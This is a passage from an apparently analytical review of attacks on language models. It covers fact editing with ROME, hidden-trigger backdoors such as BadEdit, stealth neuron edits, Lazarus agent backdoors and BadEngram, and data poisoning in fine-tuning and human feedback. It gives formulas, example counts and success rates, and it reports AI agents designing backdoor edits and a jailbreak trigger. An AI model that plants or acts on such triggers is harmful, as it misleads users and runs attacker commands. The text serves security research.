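These figures provide the comparison with fine-tuning that PoisonGPT lacked. Unrestricted fine-tuning spread the false answer to most of the neighbours. Restricted fine-tuning left the neighbours nearly intact, but the model still favoured the true answer on more than half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbours, though its score on neighbouring facts fell by about four percentage points.

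The scores are lenient because they require only that the false answer be more probable than the true one, not that it be the model's first choice. Even so, the margins were large. After ROME edits, the false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt and 74.1 on paraphrases. The paraphrases all keep the exact wording of the subject, however, so the table does not show how often an edit carries over to a question like the student's, which described the moon landing in other words.

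Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models with 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as text from restricted fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

On average, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also shown the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their theory. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the theory fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates in that layer.

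The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would succeed. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's scores varied little across the layers Hase and colleagues tested, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which might have left the tracing effect little variation to explain. But the effect still explained little when they used paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact. Even in a task they designed to resemble causal tracing, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

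An edit at one layer may be able to override information that other layers contribute. So a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't prove that GPT-J stored the original fact there, and an attacker can choose from many layers. Tracing still seems useful for choosing which token to target, since ROME works best at the subject's last token.

### What an edited model fails to learn

An edit changes a fact in one direction only. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Mithril edited the fact stored under the description of the first man on the moon, but not the one stored under Neil Armstrong's name. A user who asked PoisonGPT who Armstrong was might well have got the correct answer, which would have contradicted the edited fact.

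The evidence is mixed on whether a model carries an edited fact over to related ones. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Edinburgh's castle, which is a sensible inference from a false premise. But this is a selected example, and *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of malicious edits, reports much worse results from a systematic test. The test used questions that combine an edited fact with others. For example, if the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a question might be "Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?"

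| After ROME edits | Edited facts recalled (%) | Combined questions, before → after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 100 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.1 | 21.5 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.9 | 16.7 → 18.3 |

The models repeated the false facts almost perfectly but seldom reasoned from them, even though Mao and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model answered any one of several phrasings correctly. Editing may not be the only cause, because the edited models answered only 51% to 59% of the individual steps correctly and so would have failed many combined questions anyway.

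Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, doubt that edits insert facts. They tested nine recent methods of the kind ROME started, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In one example, the edit changes the actor Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Editing with the negative sentence, "is not English", also makes the model answer "English" whether or not the prompt contains "not". All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets.

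The researchers think this happens because the edit links the subject's last token directly to the answer word and largely ignores the words in between. The negation test alone doesn't prove this, since language models can mishandle "not" for other reasons. But all the methods also did much worse when the researchers asked whether the new fact was true or false, a question whose answer isn't the word the edit had promoted. This link may be enough for someone spreading misinformation, because most users will ask the plain question. A user who asks the model to check the claim is more likely to notice something wrong.

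### Damage to other facts

Mao and colleagues also measured locality, the share of answers to unrelated questions that an edit leaves unchanged. After ROME edits, it was 42% for Llama3-8B, 50% for Mistral-7B and 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. An older method that barely changed the models' answers scored about 95% on the same test, so most of the shortfall comes from the editing. The loss on CounterFact was much smaller, but that test requires only that the true answer stay ahead of one particular false answer, whereas locality requires the answer itself to stay the same.

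The toy calculation shows how a change to one key can affect others that overlap with it. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a small model trained on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. The model learned facts such as which entity comes two places after another, and its hidden states formed rings that matched the orders. When the researchers used ROME to insert a false neighbour, the rings became distorted, and the distortion was greater when the new answer was farther from the old one. Accuracy on facts that should not have changed fell by about 2 percentage points when the edit moved the answer one place, and by 75 points when it moved the answer four places.

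A two-layer model is far more fragile than GPT-J, so those percentages don't apply to GPT-J. But Nishi and colleagues saw the same tendency in Llama 3 8B, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many edits at once. They inserted 36 false statements about the order of the months. The further each false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a reasoning test. If distance matters in the same way for people and places, a plausible lie may be harder to notice than an absurd one, both because it is easier to believe and because it does less damage to the rest of the model.

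Repeated editing causes further damage. ROME's formula protects the model's original keys but not those of earlier edits, so each new edit can disturb the ones before it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large the edited matrix can become as a result. The upper limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, but only with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect the earlier edits' keys. In the paper's experiments, which included GPT-J, methods that ignored earlier edits typically broke down after a few hundred edits, while those that protected them could still fail after thousands.

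They also found a way to make edits one by one that gives the same matrix as making them all at once, at least for edits to a single layer. With this method, the upper limit stays constant. Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the facts after 10,000 CounterFact edits. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

The result for Qwen3-8B makes Mithril's warning about large-scale misinformation more credible, since changing thousands of facts barely altered the model's score on a standard test. However, only 49.0% of the edits carried over to paraphrases. Locality fell to 8.8%, from 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. These locality scores are hard to judge without the unedited model's score, because models can score low on such tests even before editing. For example, Meng and colleagues found that an unedited GPT-2 XL scored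 only 24.2% on a different test of unrelated facts.

### Misinformation and bias in newer models

GPT-J had no post-training, so PoisonGPT did not show whether safety training would make a model harder to edit. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five post-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. They inserted false claims such as "Vaccines contain microchips", then asked about each claim directly, in a paraphrase, and with a related word substituted, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

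After editing with ROME, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to 90% of the direct questions, 70% of the paraphrases and 72% of the questions with a related word, up from 1%, 10% and 2%. Results varied a good deal between models, and Alpaca-7b reached only 45%, 32% and 23%. Safety training didn't prevent the edits, but they worked less reliably than the near-perfect scores on GPT-J suggest. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues required the model to produce the false answer, not just to assign it a higher probability than the true one.

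False claims in specialised language, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", were harder to insert into Llama3-8b, with figures of 52%, 47% and 29%. This is somewhat reassuring, because falsehoods about obscure medical matters are also harder for users to recognise. On Vicuna-7b, however, ROME did slightly better with specialised claims on the direct questions, at 80% against 75%.

ROME's advantage over fine-tuning also depended on the model. On Llama3-8b, fine-tuning one layer worked about as well as ROME for common misinformation, at 88%, 72% and 86%. On the first version of Mistral-7b, fine-tuning succeeded on only 29% of the direct questions, compared with 85% for ROME. An attacker who found one method weak on a model could try the other.

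Chen and colleagues then inserted single prejudiced sentences, such as "Poor performer in math is female", and measured bias with questions that don't give enough information to answer them. A typical question mentions a girl and a boy and asks for the gender of the student who is bad at mathematics. The unbiased answer is "unknown". The table gives Llama3-8b's average share of biased answers over five separate ROME edits, each inserting one sentence about gender.

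| Topic of the questions | Before editing (%) | After a gender edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 |

Chen and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" loss of fairness, but the spread from gender to race may have a less alarming explanation. Each edit replaced the answer "unknown" with a specific group, and the bias score counts any specific group as a biased answer. The edit may only have made the model name a group when the correct answer is "unknown". That would still be harmful, but it would not mean that one sentence about women had made the model more racist. A better test would check whether the groups it now names match stereotypes.

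Like Mithril, they also checked ordinary benchmarks for side effects, but they chose more relevant ones. After misinformation edits with ROME, Llama3-8b's score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on two reasoning tests hardly changed. These results support Mithril's claim that a planted falsehood may not show up in benchmark totals much better than its own ToxiGen comparison did. But some harmful edits are easier to detect. Anyone who ran the gender-bias test on both models would notice the score rising from 64% to 86%.

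Mao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ordinary benchmarks, but their work is only partly independent of Chen and colleagues' work. The two groups' figures for Llama3-8B after bias edits match to the second decimal, including the margins of error, so they probably come from the same runs. Mao and colleagues also made their own misinformation edits with ROME, which again lowered the scores by only about one percentage point.

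Both groups also tested in-context editing, which places the false statement in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Mao and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and the models accepted 87% to 95% of the false facts. An attacker cannot hide such a statement in a file of weights, so these results are weak evidence about tampered downloads. The largest models whose weights were edited in these experiments had about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models now available.

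## Can weight changes plant a hidden trigger?

An attacker can plant a trigger by changing weights directly, without poisoning training data. ROME's method for editing a fact is not enough, because it relies on the fact's subject producing roughly the same key each time, whereas a trigger has to work inside any text.

### Why one key is not enough

ROME takes its key at the subject's last token. By then attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens, so a rare trigger word has a different key in a film review than in a question about football. An edit made for the key in the review affects the trigger in the question only to the extent that the two keys overlap. The edit also affects the review without the trigger, because the edited key carries information about both.

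As a simplified example, suppose the trigger's key in any text is 0.8 times a direction specific to the trigger plus 0.6 times a direction specific to the text. Suppose also that all these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that C is the identity matrix. By the leak formula for ROME, an edit for the trigger in one text then applies at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of full strength to the trigger in a new text. It applies at 0.6, nearly as much, to the first text without the trigger.

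Suppose the editor uses n texts and requires the same full change for each of their keys. The smallest matrix change that does this has strength 0.64n/(0.36 + 0.64n) on the trigger in a new text, and 0.6/(0.36 + 0.64n) on any of the n texts once the trigger is removed.

| Texts used | Strength on the trigger in a new text | Strength on a used text without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
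| 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The keys have only the trigger's direction in common, so that direction comes to dominate the edit. Real keys overlap less neatly, but the calculation suggests why a handful of examples might plant a hidden trigger when a single example can't.

### BadEdit

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, built an attack on this idea. The attacker collects 15 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, then copies each one with the trigger at a random position and the attacker's answer in place of the right one. For each copy, the editor computes the key at the trigger and searches, much as ROME does, for a value that makes the attacker's answer likely. The clean examples supply a second set of keys and values, which lead to the right answers. The change to the matrix is the sum of two edits:

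Δ = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹.

- The columns of K_b are the trigger's keys, and those of R_b are the gaps between the values the attacker wants and the ones the matrix returns now.
- K_c and R_c are the same for the clean examples.
- C summarises the model's usual keys, as in ROME.

The first term is the Δ that minimises ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔK_b − R_b‖², where K holds the model's usual keys. It balances preserving the values for those keys against changing the values for the trigger's keys, whereas ROME forces the new value exactly. The second term is a balancing edit that protects the task on clean text. Li and colleagues compute the two terms separately because they found the joint problem too hard, so the formula doesn't prevent one from disturbing the other. They spread the edit over three neighbouring layers and apply it in five small batches, which worked better than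 a single large one.

With the trigger present, the edited GPT-J gave the attacker's label to every film review and news item in the tests. Its accuracy on clean reviews barely changed, from 64.2% to 64.3% with a bare prompt and from 92.7% to 92.6% when the prompt included a few solved examples. Its score on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, went from 55.6% to 55.5%. The edit took 380 seconds on GPT-J and 120 seconds on the smaller GPT2-XL. The count of 15 examples excludes their clean partners and the 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text used to compute C, but an attacker can download C ready-made.

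Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 poisoned examples did much worse than BadEdit on GPT2-XL. It reached an attack success rate of 73.65% and cut the CoQA score from 44.5% to 33.4%. Using all 67,349 training examples raised the success rate to 99.4% but lowered the CoQA score slightly more. Fine-tuning that keeps the model's outputs on clean text close to the original also failed to match BadEdit with 15 examples.

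Li and colleagues then trained the backdoored models further on clean data. They used the full clean training set for the two classification tasks and Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, for the other two tasks.

| Attack success rate, before → after clean training (%) | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a film review negative | 100 → 100 | 100 → 89.3 |
| Files a news item under sports | 99.95 → 99.9 | 100 → 85.1 |
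| Names Hungarian as a person's mother tongue | 99.8 → 99.9 | 99.97 → 99.9 |
| Gives a negative opinion of any topic | 96.4 → 82.5 | 96.9 → 84.4 |

BadEdit also worked on Falcon-7B and two Llama 2 models, with success rates from 92% to 100%. But the tests of later training cover only GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old in 2024, and the training was much lighter than the post-training of a current assistant.

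The planted behaviours were also simple, each consisting of a label, a word or a stock opening. When the researchers changed the label for bad reviews from "Negative" to "Bad", the attack's success rate on GPT-J fell from 100% to 58%. The edit seems to have tied the trigger partly to the word "Negative" and partly to the idea of a bad review. Similarly, fact edits make the answer word more likely even after "not".

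### Stealth edits

BadEdit adds its change to whole matrices, so the output for every input may shift a little. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this shift by turning a single neuron into a switch. A neuron in a feed-forward network is one row of the first matrix and the matching column of the second. The row sets how strongly the neuron responds to a hidden state, and the layer adds the column to its output in proportion to that response.

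The editor picks a neuron with very small weights and rewrites its row so that it responds only when the hidden state is very close to the one at the end of a chosen prompt. The neuron's new column then steers the model to a chosen response. On other prompts the neuron doesn't activate, so the edit's only effect is to remove whatever the old neuron contributed. The algorithm finds the new column by gradient descent, although the paper's introduction describes the attack as needing no backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients. The search covers only one vector, so the attack still takes little compute.

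The share of other prompts that set off the switch by accident is limited by how often two random prompts have similar hidden states. Suppose the switch responds to a share p of random prompts. Two prompts chosen independently then both set it off with probability p². When they do, their hidden states are both close to the trigger's and therefore close to each other, so p² cannot exceed q, the share of random pairs that lie that close together. Hence p ≤ √q. If one random pair in a million is that close, at most one prompt in a thousand sets off the switch.

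Sutton and colleagues express q as an intrinsic dimension, n = −1 − log₂ q, so the limit becomes p ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2). If one pair in a million is close, n ≈ 19. In their experiments, two vectors of length 1 count as close when the cosine of the angle between them is at least about 0.98. The intrinsic dimension is usually far below the number of entries in the hidden state, and it tends to peak about halfway through the model, where the edits also worked best.

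Sutton and colleagues conclude that a model that is easier to correct this way is also more vulnerable to attack. They are right that a malicious edit to such a model is harder to detect, but the theorem limits only accidental activations and does not guarantee that the edit will produce the chosen response. An attacker could still edit a layer with low intrinsic dimension, but ordinary prompts would be more likely to reveal the change.

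The researchers inserted 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, one at a time, into Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture. For edits in the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated the edit. They also tested adding random typos to the chosen prompt or putting an unrelated sentence before it. A second theorem similarly limits the chance that a tester's fixed prompt will match a trigger the attacker picked at random.

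In the basic version of a stealth edit, the trigger is an entire prompt, so it cannot be added to other requests. This makes the edit closer to PoisonGPT than to BadEdit. It would be a poor way to mislead the public, since few users would type the exact prompt, but it could suit an attacker who plans to enter the prompt personally on a system that runs code or controls a database.

### A few neurons and an agent

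Microsoft researchers combined the neuron switch with a trigger that works in varied text. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes their method, Lazarus, which edits neurons that rarely fire in a model's last feed-forward layer. Each edited neuron forces one token of a command into the output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), and the trigger can arrive in a user's request or a tool's output. An agent built on the model would then run the command with its own permissions.

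The team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 example sessions to tune them. The model produced a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. With two larger models, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup. These rates measure how often the model wrote the command, not how often a complete attack succeeded. The edited Qwen models had a pass rate of 42.05% on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, compared with 46.59% before editing. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

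AI agents can now design such edits. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), agents edited models that handle both images and text, under rules that forbade computing gradients. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus built neurons that fire only if the trigger is present and the model has reached the right step of its output. Another, running on Mythos, changed the part of the model that processes images so that the trigger made any picture look blank and grey to the model, before safety filters stopped the run.

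### BadEngram

Some new models have a component that makes the many-keys problem easier for an attacker. Engram, a design from DeepSeek, stores learned vectors in a large table. The model looks up entries using only the last two or three tokens, so a fixed trigger retrieves the same entries whatever text surrounds it. But a gate that depends on the surrounding text controls how much of the retrieved material enters the hidden state.

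In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of memory. The team came from Pillar Security, which sells AI security tools, and the technology company Fujitsu. They first used a toy model with 14.2 million parameters. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time, while matching inputs without the trigger set off the behaviour 0.1% of the time. Success fell to 0.15% when they swapped the retrieved vectors for clean ones and to 0.32% when they closed the gates, which shows that the backdoor in the toy model acted through the memory.

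Fogel and colleagues mainly targeted Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. It has a related memory called Per-Layer Embedding. They left the memory's table unchanged and trained only the parameters that transform the retrieved vectors and control the gates, which make up 0.019% of the model. They wanted the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They used 50 harmful requests with the trigger, plus 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts without it.

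| Harmful answers from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (%) | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

The second row is a control, showing that the string alone did little to the original model. A different trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench. Every request came inside a fixed jailbreak template meant to weaken refusals, so the table doesn't show how well the trigger would work on a plainly worded request.

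IT Business Net's *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram,’ Exposing Hidden Supply-Chain Risk in Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) carries Pillar's press release, which claims more than these experiments show. It names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with the same kind of memory, but the reported attacks on large models are on Qwen and on an older DeepSeek model to which the researchers had added an Engram module. It also calls the backdoor "persistent", but Fogel and colleagues tested this only by saving and reloading the toy model, not by training it further. Pillar's claim that conventional testing would struggle to find the backdoor is plausible given the low rates without the trigger. However, the evidence on ordinary use is thin, consisting of 100 factual questions, of which the backdoored model answered 84 correctly and the original 87.

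### Comparison with PoisonGPT

All these methods require write access to the weights, though they change different parts.

| Method | Weights the attacker must change | Examples | What sets off the behaviour | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | One feed-forward matrix | One false statement | A question about the first man on the moon | 0.1% difference on ToxiGen |
| BadEdit | Matrices in three layers | 15, plus clean partners | A chosen word or phrase within the target task | About one point or less on clean accuracy (GPT-J) |
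| Stealth edit | One neuron | One prompt | That prompt, with any added errors or context | Almost no accidental activations in middle and later layers |
| Lazarus | About six to ten neurons | 23 sessions (Nemotron) | A string in a request or a tool's output | 4.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench (Qwen) |
| BadEngram | Memory parameters, 0.019% of the model | 150 prompts | A nonsense string in a harmful request | Three fewer correct answers out of 100 |

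Fogel and colleagues argue that BadEngram requires less access than earlier attacks, because a company might keep a model's memory in ordinary cloud storage and guard it less carefully than the other weights. That may become a real weakness if companies store the memory and the other weights separately. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, the memory parameters are in the same files as the rest of the model, so the attacker would have to replace part of the model's main download, much as with the other methods.

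## How does a model learn a trigger from poisoned data?

When an attacker poisons a model's data instead of editing its weights directly, training determines how the weights change. It adjusts them to lower the loss on every example. For the poisoned examples, the easiest way to do this is usually to link the target behaviour to a feature that only they have, and that feature becomes the trigger. Because the poisoned examples also share a topic and a format, the model needs clean examples with the same topic and format to learn that these don't call for the target behaviour.

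In a hypothetical example, a training set contains 1,000 film reviews. The attacker has added a made-up word to 100 negative reviews and labeled them "positive".

| Reviews | Number | Number with the label "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | 450 | 450 |
| Negative wording | 450 | 0 |
| Negative wording plus the made-up word | 100 | 100 |

A classifier that uses only the ordinary wording gets 900 of the 1,000 labels right, and one that also learns the made-up word gets them all right. Without the 450 clean negative reviews, every label would be "positive", and a classifier could fit them all by ignoring the text, without learning the made-up word.

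These poisoned reviews demonstrate the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also experimented with poison that describes the behaviour explicitly.

### How strongly one example pushes

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, worked out which examples teach a trigger best, using a simple classifier that adds up word counts:

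p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

Here p is the probability that a text is positive, xᵢ is the number of times word or phrase i occurs in it, wᵢ is its weight, and σ turns any sum into a probability. The gradient from a text labeled "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to x_T(1 − p), where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text.

Suppose the classifier gives a scathing review containing the trigger a 5% chance of being positive. If the attacker labels the review "positive", each occurrence of the trigger raises the trigger's weight with a strength of 0.95. In a glowing review with a 92% chance of being positive, the strength is only 0.08, because the review's other words already account for the label.

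Wan and colleagues used this reasoning to choose poison for language models with up to 11 billion parameters, and the attacks worked. The simple classifier is evidently a useful but incomplete guide to how the larger models behave. On sentiment tasks that were new to the model, randomly chosen texts with false labels worked better as poison than the texts this method selected, at 83.8% against 69.2%.

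### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding more clean examples to a poisoned dataset could make it more dangerous if they help the model single out the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poisoned data had little effect alone but created a backdoor once they added similar clean data.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used poisoned examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the stated criterion for a task instead of doing it properly. Each poisoned example came with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced such prompts as a safety measure, because a model that sees the request during training learns less of the behaviour. The clean examples were answers the model gave to similar tasks before this training, under an ordinary assistant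 prompt.

Clarke and colleagues then asked the model, Qwen3-8B, unrelated questions. After training on poisoned examples alone, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before any training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. Every training set had 970 examples, so the 20% mixture led to more misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt with a fifth as many poisoned examples. The effect is modest, and they measured each of the three runs per setting at its worst point, which probably makes all the rates under the inoculation prompt somewhat too high.

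Other experiments produced much larger effects.

| Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Poison alone (%) | With clean data added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German if the user is called Michael | 5,000 lists of numbers | 0 | 72.0 |
| Write like a 19th-century person if the user is called Michael | 600 archaic bird names | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Read a digit with a white patch as a 7 | 500 mislabelled digits | 9.8 | 60.5 |

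In the first row's experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy, the student, showed no visible effect after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael mostly in German and everyone else in English.

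The additional training steps don't explain this, because training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated German answers in all nine versions the researchers tried.

In the digit experiment, the patch appeared only on images of 0 to 4 during training, and the test used patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 created the backdoor. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the clean data had to show the same digits as the poisoned data, without the patch.

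### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Each poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. Let θ be the amount of the trait in the poisoned examples, such as the tendency to answer in German. Leaving out random noise, the fit divides θ between the task and the trigger by minimising

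n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trig².

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- b_task and b_trig are the amounts of the trait that the fit ties to the task and to the trigger.
- q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same task.
- a and c are the penalties for tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the network represents a whole task more strongly than a name, so a smaller change in the weights is enough.

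Setting the derivatives to zero gives (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig, and both sides equal n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig). Solving for the trigger's share of the trait gives

L = b_trig/θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500. "Similar" means q = 1 and "unrelated" means q = 0.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share tied to the task (%) | Share tied to the trigger (%) |
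|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 96 | 3 |
| 100,000 | none | 97 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 similar | 52 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 similar | 19 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 similar | 1 | 76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 96 | 3 |
| 500 | 100,000 similar | less than 1 | 25 |

When trained only on poisoned data, the model learns the trait but ties it to writing lists of numbers. A tester who chats with the model won't see the trait, because the chat contains no lists to continue. Each clean list increases the penalty for tying the trait to this task, so the model ties it to the trigger instead. The shares don't add up to 100% because the penalties leave part of the trait unlearned.

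Measurements of the German-speaking students' hidden states agree with this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's hidden state, and how far training shifted each student's hidden state in the same direction. The instruction shifted the hidden state by 736 units. Training on poison alone shifted a student's hidden state by 100 units on prompts naming Michael and 51 on other prompts, too little to change the language of its answers. Training on the mixture shifted it by 600 units on prompts naming Michael and about 29 on the others.

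*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation on older and smaller models, describes another internal sign of a learned trigger. In backdoored classifiers, the trigger drew attention away from meaningful words. In one example, an attention component that normally focused on "brilliant" focused instead on the trigger word "entirely".

### What the regression leaves out

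In the regression, no amount of poisoned data alone ties much of the trait to the trigger. But Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean data. The regression also can't explain why the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered so much. Gemma never answered in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent.

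Clean data doesn't always strengthen poison. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, with no trigger or clean data, made 19% to 25% of its answers misaligned. When the researchers put an inoculation prompt on those examples and added 30,000 clean ones, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned with the prompt and 3% to 5% without it. Here the clean data mainly confined the misbehaviour to the trigger, and the researchers found no case with this dataset where the poison needed clean data to work.

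Clarke and colleagues tested only two language models, with about four and eight billion parameters. In all but one set of tests, they trained small add-on matrices instead of the models' full weights. They wrote or selected the poison themselves and mostly used one name as the trigger. They did not test pretraining, where the effect might matter less because poisoned web pages are nearly always mixed with many clean ones. It matters more for developers who buy or download a fine-tuning dataset. Developers who test the dataset by training a model on it alone may find it harmless, then create the backdoor when they mix in their own data.

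### Poison in instruction tuning

Attackers can poison training data at several stages after pretraining. Experiments in 2023 established this for instruction tuning and for human preference data. Their numbers are now dated, but they still show how much the effect of poisoning differs between the two stages.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each with a written instruction and example answers. Developers often collect these examples from the public. Wan and colleagues trained versions of the language model T5 on ten sets of sentiment and toxicity examples, five of which they had poisoned to link "James Bond" with positive labels. They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

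After training on data that included 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, a model with three billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't fall. The model learned the poison later than the tasks. After two of the ten passes through the data, its accuracy was 4.5 percentage points below the final level, but the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time.

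A more ambitious attack aimed to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. Its 756 poisoned examples trained the model to answer with the trigger phrase itself. When the examples came from only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an untampered model. When the same number of examples covered 36 tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. This agrees with Clarke and colleagues' account, since a model can tie the behaviour to the task when the poison covers only one or two. The model also learned a cruder behaviour than the attacker intended, usually producing only a character or two instead of the trigger phrase.

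Wan and colleagues warned that larger models were easier to poison. This was true when the attack aimed for a positive label, but in the attack on arbitrary tasks the largest model lost fewer points (25.0) than the smallest (36.9). Cai, Khachaturov and colleagues found broader evidence for the warning in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, where the larger of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly.

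### Poison in human preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping that the word will later make the model give harmful answers to any request.

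The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, a version with seven billion parameters preferred the safer answer in 73.3% of test pairs containing the secret word. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, this fell to 42.5%. On pairs without the secret word, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

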